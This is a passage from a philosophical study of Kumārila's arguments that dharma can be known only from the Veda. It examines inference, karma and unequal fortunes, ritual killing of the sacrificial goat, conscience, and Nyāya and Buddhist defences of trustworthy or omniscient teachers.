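Inferences about smoke do not face this regress in the same form. A sceptic can fairly ask how anyone gets from smoke and fire in a few kitchens to all smoke everywhere, and the answer may be difficult, but there are at least observed cases to start from. There are none linking the agnihotra to heaven. Kumārila's argument therefore does not require any particular solution to the general problem about inference, because even someone who lets people generalize very freely will want at least one example.

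Buddhist epistemologists raised a different objection, that perception alone cannot supply what inference needs. To use smoke as a sign, a person must recognize it as smoke, which takes a concept, and they believed that perception is free of concepts. Kumārila answered that perception can develop in stages. A person is first aware of a bare object, as an infant is. He then recognizes it as a cow with the help of memory, while his senses are still in contact with it, and this recognition is perception too. Kumārila compares this to a person who enters a closed room from outside and at first cannot make out the things in it. Nobody concludes that the things are invisible. But if someone looks at something, shuts his eyes and only then decides what it was, his decision does not count as perception.

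According to Dixit's *Means of Valid Cognition Other Than Verbal Testimony*, Kumārila concluded that every means of knowledge presupposes perception and that people can perceive what things have in common. He needs a view like this to say that perception supplies the materials of inference. But the result for dharma would be much the same on the Buddhist view, because even if the mind constructs the concept of smoke, a person must still have seen smoke and fire before he can connect them.

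An opponent in the *Ślokavārttika* points out that the Veda also depends on perception, since people have to hear its words. Kumārila holds that the Veda does not face the same difficulty as inference, because a listener need not perceive what the words are about, whereas a person who uses a sign must already know how it is connected with what it signifies. He similarly denies that hearers infer the meaning of an ordinary sentence from the meanings of its words. They would first have to know the sentence's meaning in order to learn the connection, and they often hear sentences that are new to them.

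Dixit thinks this excludes only the simplest kind of inference. A hearer could reason that sentences with a certain structure have a certain type of meaning, and so work out the meaning of a sentence he has never heard. This is a good objection, and it suggests a way to infer something new about dharma. If a person knew that several rites of a certain type lead to heaven, he might infer that another rite of the same type does too. But he would have to learn about those first few rites by some means other than inference.

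Kumārila adds that inference does not reveal what a thing is. If people knew dharma only by inference, what they inferred would have no definite character. A man who sees the smoke on the hill can infer fire because he already knows from elsewhere what fire is like. Someone who had never come across fire could conclude at most that something was producing the smoke, without knowing that it could cook food or burn down a house.

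Comparison fails because it depends on observed similarity. The traveller can identify the cow-like animal in the forest only because he knows what cows look like and can see the animal in front of him. A person might notice that the agnihotra resembles serving food to a guest, but he can see only that the two actions look alike. To learn by comparison that one action is dharma, he would have to know already that a similar action is dharma, and he has not perceived this about any action.

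### Unequal fortunes

A more serious proposal starts from the observation that some people are born healthy and rich and others sick and poor, and that often nothing they have done in this life explains the difference. Perhaps they brought merit or demerit with them from earlier lives. This fits Kumārila's view of ordinary actions. As Ujjwala Jha explains, he held that when the result of study or farming comes later, the action must have left behind an unseen potency that lasts until then. She argues that this kind of explanation, applied to good and bad actions in general, can account for the disparities between people's lives.

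Kumārila treats the proposal mainly as a case of postulation, since it assumes an unseen cause to explain an observed fact. He thinks the same reply also answers the version that presents it as an ordinary inference from effect to cause. Saying that some people are fortunate by nature would not be enough to answer the proposal, because the same man can be rich at one time and poor at another, although his nature has presumably not changed.

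According to Dixit, Kumārila is forced to concede that people can posit an unseen cause in this way. He could hardly object to all unseen causes, since Mīmāṃsakas regularly posit imperceptible capacities to explain what they observe. But he argues that positing this one doesn't tell a person whether sacrifice brings suffering and slaughter brings pleasure, or the reverse, or which actions lead to heaven and which to children. Until people have a definite idea about this, Kumārila says, they will not be led to do anything.

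Suppose a man was born rich because of something he did in a previous life. His neighbours have no record of that life, so they cannot tell which of his actions was responsible. Nor can they find out by comparing people who sacrifice with people who do not, because the results may come only in some future life. Their evidence is consistent with his having become rich either by sacrificing animals or by refusing to. Pointing to rich and poor people would therefore not have shown the Jainas, who also believed that actions bear fruit in later lives, that they were wrong to condemn animal sacrifice.

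Kumārila allowed that reasoning might lead a person to conclude that some actions are dharma, but held that only the Veda could show which ones. The Naiyāyika Udayana accepted the unseen effects of past conduct as the cause of the differences in the world. On the Nyāya view that Ujjwala Jha describes, God must distribute happiness and suffering according to each person's unseen merit and demerit, so people cannot accuse him of favouritism.

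A Naiyāyika who infers that merit exists has established "dharma" in his own school's sense, but he still does not know how to acquire it. In Ganganatha Jha's translation, the Vaiśeṣika philosopher Praśastapāda says that dharma is a quality the senses cannot perceive and that the Veda and smṛti lay down the means to it. According to *Indian Logic Part 03*, Jayanta also regarded the Veda as a valid source of dharma. Except in the case of sages, these philosophers agreed with Mīmāṃsā that people need scripture to learn which actions to perform.

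Even the general conclusion is open to doubt. A Cārvāka, who does not believe in rebirth, can say that a child is rich because its parents are rich. His opponent may ask why this person was born to those parents, but the question assumes that the person already existed and could have been born to someone else. Illness, war and luck also make some people's lives much worse than others'. The proposal convinces only someone who already thinks that differences in fortune must be caused by people's own conduct, and observation does not establish that assumption.

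Kumārila denies reason even a partial role in knowing dharma. An opponent suggests that people know dharma by postulation and the Veda together, with postulation supplying the general idea and the Veda the details. Kumārila replies that anyone who learns the details also learns the general fact. A student who hears that the agnihotra leads to heaven does not need a separate argument that some action has an unseen result. This shows that the argument from fortunes is unnecessary for someone who has already learned the Veda, as Jaimini's intended reader has, but not that it would teach nothing to someone who has never heard the Veda. If unequal fortunes did require unseen merit, that person would know that some actions matter beyond this life before knowing which ones.

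### Principles known by reason alone

Kumārila assumes that a person can learn an invariable relation only by perceiving cases of it or by inferring it from something else. The many philosophers who have held that reason itself supplies basic moral principles would reject this assumption. Reason in their sense is not among the means of knowledge that Kumārila recognized. If he assumes without argument that there is no such source, he begs the question against them.

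Whether this matters depends on what they claim to know. A philosopher who thinks that reason reveals moral principles need not also think it reveals that pouring milk into a fire leads to heaven. That claim is about what one event causes, and he would probably agree that nobody could discover it by thinking about milk and fire. Kumārila's argument is strong against this sort of inference, and it does not depend on a controversial view of morality.

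Not all of Mīmāṃsā's dharma is ritual, and a defender of reason may claim to know the moral part by reason. Immanuel Kant, the best-known defender of the view that morality comes from reason, discusses a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he knows he will not keep. Kant argues that this man could not will everyone in difficulty to do the same, because then nobody would believe such promises. Kumārila's remark about definite character suggests a reply. To recognize certain words as a promise, a person must already understand that they put the speaker under an obligation. Kant's argument may then only draw out what was already in the idea of a promise, much as a person who recognizes a śiṃśapā can tell that it is a tree. It would not explain how anyone first learned that such obligations exist.

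This reply does not work as well against the principle that it is wrong to make someone suffer for no reason. People can recognize suffering without using a moral concept, and the word's meaning does not include the wrongness of causing it. A defender of reason will say that anyone who understands the principle can see that it is true. Kumārila could dismiss this as a hunch, as he dismisses a yogi's awareness of the future. But under his own doctrine of intrinsic validity, he has to say what overrides this judgment. He cannot just object that no one has perceived the wrongness, because the defender never claimed to have learned the principle through perception.

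Kumārila could instead argue that since people learn about smoke, trees and stars by observing them, they presumably learn every other general truth that way too. But mathematics looks like an exception, since nobody found out by counting that there is no largest number. Kumārila would have to explain how people know this before he could insist that moral principles must come from perception or scripture. Someone could accept everything Kumārila says about the agnihotra and still think that people can know cruelty is wrong without the Veda or an inference from experience.

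## Benefit, harm and conscience as signs of right and wrong

Most people who judge an action without consulting scripture look at whom it helps and whom it hurts. Some of Kumārila's opponents based an inference about dharma on this habit. They argued that an act is right if it gives another creature pleasure and wrong if it gives pain, and that after death the agent will receive the same kind of thing he gave. This looks more promising than inferring that the agnihotra leads to heaven, because pain is a sign that everyone can observe. If the inference works, people can also use it to judge the Veda's commands.

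### The goat for Agni and Soma

The usual test case was the goat that priests offer to the gods Agni and Soma during a soma sacrifice, a rite in which they press and offer the juice of a plant. A Vedic command prescribes the offering, which requires killing the goat, but Mīmāṃsakas also recognized a Vedic prohibition on harming any living being.

Critics expected the sacrificer to suffer for the killing, as in a Buddhist story in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Health and Wealth*. A man who has established a regular animal sacrifice asks his family on his deathbed to continue it. Because of the killing, he is reborn as a bull in his own home, and his family slaughters him in one life after another. As they lead him away for the sixty-first time, a monk takes pity on him.

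Jainas argued by formal inference that killing an animal at a sacrifice brings demerit because it destroys life, as killing an animal anywhere else does, and the animal's pain is the same in both cases. If killing earned merit, they added, fishermen and bird-catchers would be religious men. In *Prolegomena to Prakritica et Jainica*, Banerjee quotes a verse in which the speaker asks who will go to hell if people can reach heaven by putting up a sacrificial post, killing animals and making mud with their blood.

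Defenders of sacrifice could have replied with a list of those who benefit. In the *Syadvada Manjari*, the Jaina commentator Malliṣeṇa sets out such a reply before attacking it. According to this reply, guests visibly enjoy the food, and contented ancestors make their descendants prosper. Later authors said that the goat benefits too, because the rite takes it to heaven and so does it no violence. Elisa Freschi's *General and specific rules in Mīmāṃsā* (2020) calls this solution ad hoc. Cārvākas objected to it by asking why the sacrificer does not offer his own father if the victim goes to heaven.

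Kumārila argued that benefit and harm are not signs of dharma, and he did not base his case on any of these benefits.

### Like for like

Kumārila makes the argument near the end of the *Ślokavārttika*'s chapter on aphorism 1.1.2, the codanā chapter, which Kataoka's *Kumārila on Truth, Omniscience, and Killing* (2011) edits and translates. He grants that the victim suffers, but someone who sees this learns only about the victim. The killer is not in pain at that moment and may even be enjoying himself. To conclude that the killer will suffer in a later life, the observer needs an invariable relation between one creature's pain now and another's pain after death, and nobody has ever observed the pain after death.

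The opponent argues by analogy with giving. He says that a gift makes the recipient happy and the giver will be happy in return after death, so a killer should expect to suffer as his victim did. But no one has seen the giver's happiness after death either. People believe in it because scripture promises it, so an opponent who accepts what scripture teaches about gifts needs a reason to reject what it teaches about sacrificing the goat.

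The comparison between a gift and a sacrifice is also inexact. The recipient of a gift feels pleasure, and in a sacrifice the recipient is the god, not the goat, which is the thing given. If the agent's reward matches what the recipient feels, the sacrificer should expect pleasure. A Mīmāṃsaka cannot rely much on this argument, since Śabara allowed that the gods may be only words, but the critic still has to decide whose feelings count before he can draw his conclusion.

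In ordinary life, people who hurt others often get hurt themselves, because victims and their relatives take revenge and kings punish. The critic might appeal to this experience instead, but a goat cannot take revenge or punish anyone. Experience of human retaliation therefore doesn't support the idea that a killer will suffer in return when nobody is pursuing him.

### Prayers, liquor and the teacher's wife

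Kumārila uses other examples to argue against benefit and harm as a general test of right and wrong. Reciting prayers quietly to oneself and drinking liquor neither help nor hurt anyone else, so by this test both should be morally indifferent. Yet his readers believed that recitation earns merit and that drinking is a serious sin. Brahmin law books prescribe a penance even for a soma sacrificer who accidentally smells a drinker's breath. He must plunge into water, recite a Vedic hymn three times and eat clarified butter, although he has apparently injured no one.

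The third example is a man who sleeps with his teacher's wife, which the law books rank with killing a Brahmin. In Kumārila's telling, the woman enjoys it, so on the opponent's principle the man has benefited her. Kumārila remarks that the man would then earn a great deal of merit, even if he went to her with a heavy heart, because the benefit is so great.

| Act | Effect on others | Verdict by benefit and harm | Kumārila's verdict |
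|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting prayers | none | indifferent | right |
| Drinking liquor | none | indifferent | wrong |
| Sleeping with the teacher's wife | pleasure | right | wrong |
| Killing the goat for Agni and Soma | pain | wrong | right |

The test also depends on beliefs about what is good for a creature, and these cannot always be checked by observation. Kumārila mentions a group called the "liberators from rebirth" (saṃsāramocakas), who considered killing meritorious. According to other accounts, they believed they were releasing miserable creatures from their present lives. Opponents of Vedic sacrifice also disagreed among themselves. Buddhists admired stories in which the future Buddha gives his own body to a starving animal. Granoff's *Violence of Non-Violence* describes how Jainas condemned the gift as violence, partly because it leads those who eat him into sin. Both sides knew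 who ate and who died in these stories, but they disagreed about whether he had done good.

Such cases do not make every judgment of harm doubtful. The "liberators" needed a theory about rebirth to regard killing as a kindness, but a person can see without any theory that a goat struggling for breath is suffering.

### The uneasy heart

Conscience may be another sign. The man who went to his teacher's wife did so with a heavy heart, and perhaps his unease shows that he was doing wrong, even though everyone he could see was pleased. Conscience would also cover the cases that the test of benefit and harm misses, since a Brahmin who drank liquor would presumably feel uneasy too.

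Kumārila argues that if the man relies on inference alone and ignores prohibitions, he has no reason to be uneasy, since he has seen no pain. He is uneasy because he already believes that he must not do this, and he learned that from a prohibition. The opponent's argument is therefore circular. He says that the act is wrong because it causes unease, but it causes unease only because the man thinks it wrong. Kumārila adds that a foreigner who knows nothing of the Brahmins' scriptures feels no distress about such things. If unease made an act wrong, the foreigner could drink without sin.

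This is a good argument about guilt, because people commonly feel guilty about whatever their upbringing taught them to avoid, and they stop feeling guilty if they come to think the rule was baseless. Guilt may remind people of what they believe, but it gives them no further reason to believe it.

This argument works less well against distress at another creature's suffering. A child who has never heard that killing is forbidden may cry when the priests suffocate the goat. The Brahmins' own ritual texts show signs of similar discomfort. In the *Śatapatha Brāhmaṇa*, the priests turn away to avoid seeing the animal die, and they give the order to "quiet" it, not to kill it. According to *History of Vegetarianism in India*, the belief that ritual could magically do away with killing and injury was integral to the ritualists' worldview. People who believed this evidently felt that the killing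 was a problem, even though the Veda had commanded it.

Kumārila could answer that these priests knew the general prohibition on harming living beings but had not understood its limits. That may be true of the priests, but it does not explain the child's distress. A better answer is that such distress does not show that an act is wrong, since the child would also cry if she saw a surgeon cut into her brother. Sympathy can arise without any belief about what is forbidden, so it does not settle the question. Guilt does include a judgment that the act was wrong, but the person must have got that judgment from some other source.

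### What a command changes

Kumārila concludes that people who want to know right from wrong should set benefit and harm aside and look for a command or a prohibition. Killing a goat for no ritual purpose is wrong, since the Veda forbids harming living beings, but killing one for Agni and Soma is not wrong, since the Veda prescribes it, even though the goat suffers equally in both cases.

On this view, other killings are sinful because the Veda forbids them, not simply because they are killings, so the Jaina inference does not apply to a killing that the Veda commands. Later logicians used the sacrifice as a textbook example of an inference based on the wrong feature. They compared the critic to someone who infers smoke wherever there is fire, when only fire with wet fuel produces smoke.

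The Veda commands the sacrifice of a goat but forbids harm to any living being. One solution is to treat the command as a specific rule that overrides the general one. Freschi notes that Kataoka attributed this solution to Kumārila in a 2012 article, but she argues that Kumārila adopted a different one. Mīmāṃsakas distinguished the result a person seeks from the means of achieving it. In Freschi's reading, Kumārila takes the prohibition to cover killing only when it is the result sought. The sacrificer seeks heaven, and the goat's death is a means to it, whereas in a rite for killing an enemy, the death is the result he seeks.

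This reading suits a school that could not admit that any Vedic sentence fails. If the prohibition never applied to killing within a rite, then neither rule overrides the other, and the school does not have to explain how an overridden rule keeps its authority. But the reading seems to make the prohibition too narrow. A butcher kills for money and a hungry man for food, so both of them also kill only as a means. Kumārila certainly did not want to excuse them, and he presumably has to say that a killing escapes the prohibition only when a Vedic command has made it a means. Followers of Prabhākara looked at the motive instead. They argued that the butcher kills because he wants something, whereas the priest kills because the rite requires it.

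Other Brahmins, in the Sāṃkhya and Yoga schools, disagreed. They held that ritual killing brings demerit along with the merit of the rite. Vācaspati Miśra, writing on a Sāṃkhya text, denied that the Vedic prohibition on killing conflicts with the command to sacrifice a goat. He read the prohibition as meaning that killing harms the killer and the command as meaning that killing this goat contributes to the rite, and the same act can do both. He thought the sacrificer would put up with the bad effect, as a man bathing in a lake of nectar puts up with a spark of fire.

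Unlike Kumārila's, Vācaspati's proposal takes the prohibition literally. Kumārila can reply that a sentence forbidding an action does not apply to sacrificers whom another sentence orders to perform it. However, both sides are now trying to settle the question by interpreting the Veda, roughly as Kumārila thought they should, and neither is relying on the goat's pain.

Jainas had no reason to accept Kumārila's terms. The Jaina monk Hemacandra, whose verses the *Syadvada Manjari* explains, denied that the sacrifice is an exception to the rule against killing. He argued that an exception must serve the same purpose as its rule. For example, a Jaina monk normally accepts only pure food, to maintain his self-restraint, and in an emergency he may accept other food for the same reason. The sacrifice fails this test because the rule against killing protects people from a bad rebirth, while sacrifices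 are performed to get heaven or prosperity. Hemacandra compares those who sacrifice to a man who kills his son because he wants to be king. This objection works against defenders who call the sacrifice an exception, but not against the position Freschi finds in Kumārila, that the rule never covered sacrifice.

Halbfass (1991), in *Vedic Apologetics, Ritual Killing, and the Foundations of Ethics*, treats this defence of sacrifice as a theory of how people know right from wrong. According to a summary in *Book Reviews*, his earlier study of the same material concluded that, for Kumārila, even non-injury is valid only so far as scripture commands it. Readers who admire the Indian tradition of non-violence may find this the most disturbing part of the theory, because Kumārila forbids killing most animals but gives no reason to spare them apart from the text.

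In "The Significance of Kumārila's Philosophy" (1997), John Taber welcomed Halbfass's essay as a correction to earlier scholarship, which had concentrated on Kumārila's theory of knowledge, metaphysics and philosophy of language. Taber considers all of these subordinate to the defence of dharma. That interpretation seems right, and it makes the verses on killing more important than their position at the end of a long chapter suggests. If the test of benefit and harm worked, people would not need the Veda for much of morality, however well Kumārila had defended it as a source.

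Kumārila's theory can be read in two ways, and Halbfass's phrase "foundations of ethics" fits both. On the first reading, the Vedic prohibition makes killing wrong, and killing would not be wrong without it. On the second, killing leads to a bad result whether or not the Veda prohibits it, but people can learn this only from the prohibition. The arguments about pain and unease support only the second, more modest reading, because they concern what people can infer. They do not show that a goat's suffering has nothing to do with why killing it is wrong.

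### Readers who do not accept the prohibitions

The examples of prayer and liquor are persuasive only to someone who already shares Kumārila's moral view of these acts. A Cārvāka would say that muttered prayers earn nothing and that a man who drinks quietly at home does no wrong. Many readers will accept that the foreigner drinks without sin, which Kumārila thinks absurd. They have no reason to give up a principle because it conflicts with a prohibition they have never accepted.

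Buddhists and Jainas were in a more difficult position because they condemned drinking too. The Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu, who wrote in the 4th or 5th century, discussed a distinction that helps them, between acts that are wrong by nature and acts that are wrong because the Buddha prohibited them. Drinking can belong to the second group, since the Buddha prohibited it because drunk people become careless and break other precepts. On this account, harm explains the prohibition in a way that anyone can understand. Recitation can similarly be good if it steadies the reciter's mind.

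The teacher's wife is a more persuasive example, because many people who reject the Brahmins' rules would still disapprove. But they would probably object that Kumārila leaves out the teacher, who took the student into his house, trusted him, and would be badly hurt if he found out. Kumārila could stipulate that the teacher never finds out. Anyone who still thinks the act wrong must then admit that the pleasure and pain people actually feel do not decide every case. But the obvious explanation is that the student betrayed the teacher's trust, which a person can recognize without having heard of the Veda.

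Kumārila's examples also do not refute the critic of sacrifice. Prayer is right without helping others, drinking is wrong without hurting them, and sleeping with the teacher's wife is wrong although it gives pleasure. These cases count against the claim that benefit and harm are the whole of morality, but the critic needs only the principle that it is wrong to inflict serious pain on a creature without a sufficient reason. He can hold this while admitting that some harmless acts are wrong too. To refute him, Kumārila would have to produce an act that inflicts such pain without a sufficient reason and is nevertheless right, but the only painful act on his list is the sacrifice, which is the case in dispute.

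People justify the harm in surgery by the patient's recovery and the harm in punishment by the criminal's offence, so neither example justifies the harm in sacrifice. A Mīmāṃsaka may reply that the sacrificer also has a sufficient reason, which is heaven. But he knows about heaven only from the Veda, so someone who does not yet accept the Veda cannot check this reason for killing a goat.

Kumārila's argument against retribution differs in that it does not require the reader to share any of his prohibitions. Nobody can infer from a victim's pain that the killer will suffer after death, so the Jainas and Buddhists who believed this had to learn it in some other way. They said they had learned it from teachers who could see the results of actions directly.

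## The word of a knower: the Buddha, the Jina and the God of Nyāya

People rely on others for much that they cannot find out for themselves, as when a patient takes a medicine that a doctor recommends or a traveller follows directions from someone who knows the road. Many of Kumārila's opponents thought that people learn dharma in the same way, from a teacher who perceived it directly and told others about it. Buddhists believed that this teacher was the Buddha, and Jainas that he was the Jina ("conqueror"), a title they gave to Mahāvīra and the line of teachers before him. Naiyāyikas came to believe that he was God and that the Veda was his teaching.

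### The trustworthy speaker

Nyāya supplied a general theory of testimony to support this view. In aphorism 1.1.7 of the *Nyāyasūtra*, the school's founding text, Gautama defines testimony as the instruction of a trustworthy speaker (āpta). Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary in about the 5th century, explains that such a speaker knows the matter directly, wants to convey it as he knows it, and can express it. The speaker need not be holy or learned, and Vātsyāyana says the definition covers sages, Āryas and foreigners. The Nyāya writer Vācaspati Miśra gives the example of a robber who has just taken everything a traveller owns. The traveller can trust the robber's directions to the next town, because the robber no longer has a motive to mislead him.

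The traveller can also check the directions by following them. But in his next aphorism Gautama extends testimony to things that no ordinary listener can perceive in this life, such as heaven. A listener must then decide that the speaker is trustworthy without being able to check what he says.

### Medicine and spells

Gautama addresses this difficulty in aphorism 2.1.68. He argues that the Veda is reliable because its author is reliable, as is the case with spells and medical texts. Vātsyāyana develops the comparison into an induction from what people can check to what they cannot:

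1. Patients who follow the medical texts get the results that the texts promise, and spells work against poison, ghosts and lightning.
2. The texts and spells succeed because the people who taught them knew the facts, felt compassion for living beings, and wanted to describe things as they are.
3. The same people saw and taught the rest of the Veda.
4. The rest of the Veda is therefore reliable too, including what it teaches about heaven.

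Vātsyāyana adds that people can also check some of the sacrificial commands. One is that a person who wants a village should perform a certain sacrifice, and he thinks experience confirms it.

*पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः* ("The Naiyāyikas on the Veda's personal origin"), a modern account of the debate, notes the objection that an author may be reliable about one subject and not about another. Someone who has found a guidebook right about ten towns will trust it about the eleventh, since the author presumably learned about all of them in the same way. But a physician learns which herb relieves a fever by treating people who have fevers, and nothing in this work would teach him about heaven or what the agnihotra does.

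Kumārila parodied the same kind of argument when Buddhists used it to defend the Buddha. He said that his own statement that the Buddha was not omniscient must be true because he had made it, just like his statement that fire is hot. He even claimed an advantage over the Buddhists, since anyone could hear him say it, whereas they still had to prove that the Buddha had said what they attributed to him. The parody is effective because Kumārila knew that fire is hot from having felt it, so his being right about fire does not show that he speaks the truth in general.

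Naiyāyikas answered by equating reliability with omniscience, and they cited medicine as evidence of extraordinary knowledge. *A Study of Jayanta Bhatta's Nyayamanjari* (Shah 1997) describes Jayanta's reply to an opponent who suggests that physicians built up their science by observing which treatments work and which do not. If that were so, Jayanta says, any of us could write a medical treatise. He thinks the subject is too vast for one person to test, so Caraka, the traditional author of one of the great medical works, must have perceived all of it directly. When Caraka seems wrong, Jayanta blames the people who misapplied his instructions.

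The opponent explains medicine's success better than Jayanta does. Many physicians working over generations can test what no single physician could. They can also correct their predecessors, which Jayanta denies. If medicine developed this way, its successes are not evidence that anyone ever perceived a whole subject at once, let alone dharma.

### Rites that fail

Critics of the Veda used Vātsyāyana's method to reach the opposite conclusion. He quotes an opponent who points out that couples perform the putreṣṭi, the sacrifice for a son, and no son is born. The opponent argues that if the Veda is wrong where people can check it, they should conclude that it is also wrong that the agnihotra leads to heaven. Vātsyāyana's own argument has the same form, so he cannot object to the reasoning and has to dispute the evidence.

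He replies that a rite fails when something is wrong with the action, the performer or the materials. The priests may have left out a step or mispronounced a formula. The sacrificer may be ignorant or immoral, and he may have paid the priests too little or with money he acquired dishonestly. The couple may also be infertile. Vātsyāyana compares the command to the ordinary instruction that someone who wants fire should rub two pieces of wood together. If the wood is wet or worm-eaten, no fire appears, but nobody concludes that the instruction was false.

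The comparison would be convincing if people knew as much about sacrifices as they know about firewood. They can feel that wood is wet before rubbing it, and dry wood regularly catches fire. Vātsyāyana lists so many possible defects in a sacrifice that a priest could probably find one after any failure, and he mentions no one who noticed a defect beforehand and predicted the failure.

Vātsyāyana answers the charge of contradiction more successfully. The opponent objects that the Veda prescribes the agnihotra before sunrise, after sunrise and in between, but also says that dogs will eat an offering made at any of these times. Vātsyāyana replies that the warning applies to someone who adopts one of these times and then changes to another. This removes the contradiction but does not show that the Veda is true.

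Jayanta discusses the failures at length. According to Shah, his main examples are the Citrā, a rite for acquiring cattle, the Kārīrī, a rite for rain, and the sacrifice for a son. He too blames mistakes in the performance, and argues that a failure is no reason to think the Veda false, since a mistake would explain it just as well. He also says that rain often falls soon after the Kārīrī, and that his own grandfather received a village immediately after performing the appropriate rite.

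A critic replies that a man who acquires cattle after the Citrā may have received them as payment for his services. Jayanta answers that services do not always bring such rewards, or rewards of the same size, so when a reward does follow the rite, the rite must have produced it. This does not follow, because employers differ in generosity, as do kings who give away villages. Jayanta's grandfather is a single case, and Jayanta does not say how many other men performed the rite and received nothing.

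Another Mīmāṃsaka reply concerned the timing of the result. Śabara pointed out that the command about the Citrā says that cattle come from the rite, not that they come at once. Jayanta examines a more elaborate version that divides rites into three classes. The rite for rain must work in this life, rites for heaven work after death, and the rite for cattle may do either. On this view, a man who sacrifices for cattle and gets none will have them in his next life. A man who has cattle without having sacrificed must have performed the rite in a previous life.

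Jayanta rejects the division. He argues that if the rite for rain always works in this life, it can never fail when priests perform it properly, which nobody can guarantee. The theory also says that people who get cattle without the Citrā performed it in a previous life, and he asks why the same could not be true of the Kārīrī and people who get rain without a rite. The rite for rain would then no longer belong in a separate class.

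The reply about timing protects the command but makes it impossible to check. Mīmāṃsakas could accept this, because they did not base their trust in the Veda on the success of its rites, but a Naiyāyika who follows Vātsyāyana cannot, because his case for the Veda relies on parts that people have tested and found true. Blaming failures on defects creates a similar problem for him, because if a failure never counts against a rite, an occasional success is weak evidence for it.

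### God as the author

Jayanta has a further reason not to rest his case on medicine. *पौरुषेयत्वे नैयायिकाः* explains that he attributes the medical works to human authors such as Caraka and the Veda to God, so he cannot argue, as Vātsyāyana did, that the same people taught both. For him medicine is only an example of the general rule that what a trustworthy author composes is true. He therefore has to show separately that the Veda has a trustworthy author.

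Jayanta first argues that the Veda consists of sentences and that sentences need an author, as cloth needs a weaver. When the Mīmāṃsaka says that the Veda is no ordinary text, Jayanta answers that it must then have had an extraordinary author, just as mountains need a greater maker than pots do. He thinks this author had to know how a rite performed today will affect someone in another life, which requires knowing the whole world and every being in it. He concludes that the author is the God who created the world. He assigns all four Vedas to the same God because their teachings are interconnected. Since the world is periodically destroyed and created again, God either composes a new Veda each time or recalls the earlier one.

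God also fits the definition of a trustworthy speaker exactly. According to Shah's *Indian Logic Part 02*, Jayanta says that God perceives dharma directly, wishes to share his knowledge out of compassion, and speaks by composing the Veda and other scriptures. Making God the speaker removes the mystery in Vātsyāyana's argument of how human sages came to know such things, because a creator does not have to acquire his knowledge by practice.

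Udayana defended the same position in his *Nyāyakusumāñjali* ("Handful of Nyāya Flowers"). He argued that the truth of what people learn from words depends on the quality of the source, that the destruction of the world would break any human chain of teachers, and that no one except God deserves complete confidence on such matters. In a commentary on Vācaspati's work, he distinguishes two kinds of trustworthy speaker. People can trust an ordinary speaker only after finding him honest and well informed on many occasions. Udayana considers this unnecessary for an omniscient speaker, because whatever proves that he exists also proves that he is free from ignorance, desire and hatred.

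A proof of God's existence must not rely on the Veda, or it would be circular. Udayana's best-known argument is that the earth is an effect, like a pot, so it must have had a maker who knew the materials and how to combine them. If this argument succeeds, a Naiyāyika can establish God first and then the Veda's reliability.

The maker of the earth would presumably know a great deal about matter, but Udayana still has to show that this maker knows dharma. Naiyāyikas say that God must know it, since he gives people the fortunes their past conduct deserves, but a Cārvāka will deny that people's fortunes are deserved. It is also unclear how anyone could connect this God with the Veda in particular. Jayanta's Mīmāṃsaka asks how a witness at the creation could have told whether God was composing the Veda or only reciting an older one. Jayanta can appeal to the tradition that the Veda was composed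 by Prajāpati, whom he identifies with God, but his opponents understand that tradition differently.

Buddhists could say that their scripture had a trustworthy author too. Jayanta's first response is that a scripture counts as the work of such an author only if the "great people" (mahājana) accept it. He means those who observe the Brahmins' system of classes and stages of life. These people already accept the Veda, so a Buddhist has no reason to let them decide.

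Jayanta also reports more generous views. According to one, God composed all the scriptures, appearing as the Buddha, the Jina and other teachers to suit different kinds of people. A critic asks whether a scripture he writes today will soon be authoritative too. Defenders of this view answer that a genuine scripture must be widely accepted among cultivated people and must not look like a recent novelty, come from greed or strike people as abominable. These are sensible precautions against fraud, but they do not help someone choose between the Veda's command to kill a goat and the Jina's condemnation of it, since both scriptures are old and have many cultivated followers.

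### Who could recognize an omniscient teacher?

Kumārila had already attacked the idea of a teacher who knows dharma directly, in verses 110–155 of the *Ślokavārttika*'s codanā chapter, mostly with the Buddha in mind, and again in the *Bṛhaṭṭīkā*. In passages from the later work he seems to concede a lot by saying that he has no objection to a person who knows everything except dharma. Buddhists replied that such a person would not know everything. Still, the concession shows that Kumārila cared about keeping the Veda as the only authority on what people ought to do.

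After arguing that perception cannot take in everything, he turns to the evidence for an omniscient teacher. Nobody sees one today, and nobody can establish that one existed in the past. If the Buddha's followers appeal to his scripture, they reason in a circle, because they trust the scripture on the basis of his omniscience, and their evidence for his omniscience is that same scripture. If other people wrote the passages that praise the Buddha, his followers need a reason to believe those people.

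Kumārila then argues that the Buddha's contemporaries could not have known he was omniscient unless they were omniscient themselves, because they would have had to compare what he knew with everything there is to know. He tells the Buddhists that they will therefore have to assume many omniscient people to vouch for one. Later generations are in no better position, since they depend on what the contemporaries reported.

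Kumārila's argument is too strong as a general claim about expertise. A beginner at chess can tell that a master plays far better than he does, but only because he can see who wins. The Buddha's contemporaries could check what he said about the road to the next village, and perhaps about their own states of mind, but not what he said about someone's next life. The argument therefore works for the kind of knowledge that Kumārila wanted to exclude.

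Kumārila adds that even an omniscient Buddha could not have taught anyone. Teaching is an action, people act because they want something, and Buddhists say that the Buddha was free from desire. Some Buddhists said that he never had to do anything and that teachings came out of the walls in his presence, as a wish-granting jewel produces whatever people want. Kumārila remarks that this will appeal to believers, but others may wonder whether a voice from a wall belongs to the Buddha or to an invisible demon who wants to deceive them.

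### Replies on behalf of the Buddha

An essay in *Reverberations of Dharmakirti's Philosophy* notes that Dignāga and Dharmakīrti discussed yogic perception without asking whether a yogi could become omniscient. Buddhists of their school began to defend omniscience systematically in the 8th century, largely in response to Brahmin critics. Śāntarakṣita devoted the long final chapter of his *Tattvasaṃgraha* ("Compendium of Realities") to the subject.

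He replies to the objection that nobody sees an omniscient person by saying that Kumārila can speak only for his own perception, unless he is omniscient himself. Jayanta later gave the same kind of reply on behalf of sages. An omniscient person might also be aware of his own omniscience, and then at least one person would perceive it. This reply draws on Dharmakīrti's distinction between two kinds of failure to perceive. If I see no pot on a well-lit table, there is no pot on it. But if I see no ghost, there may still be one, because a ghost isn't something I could expect to see.

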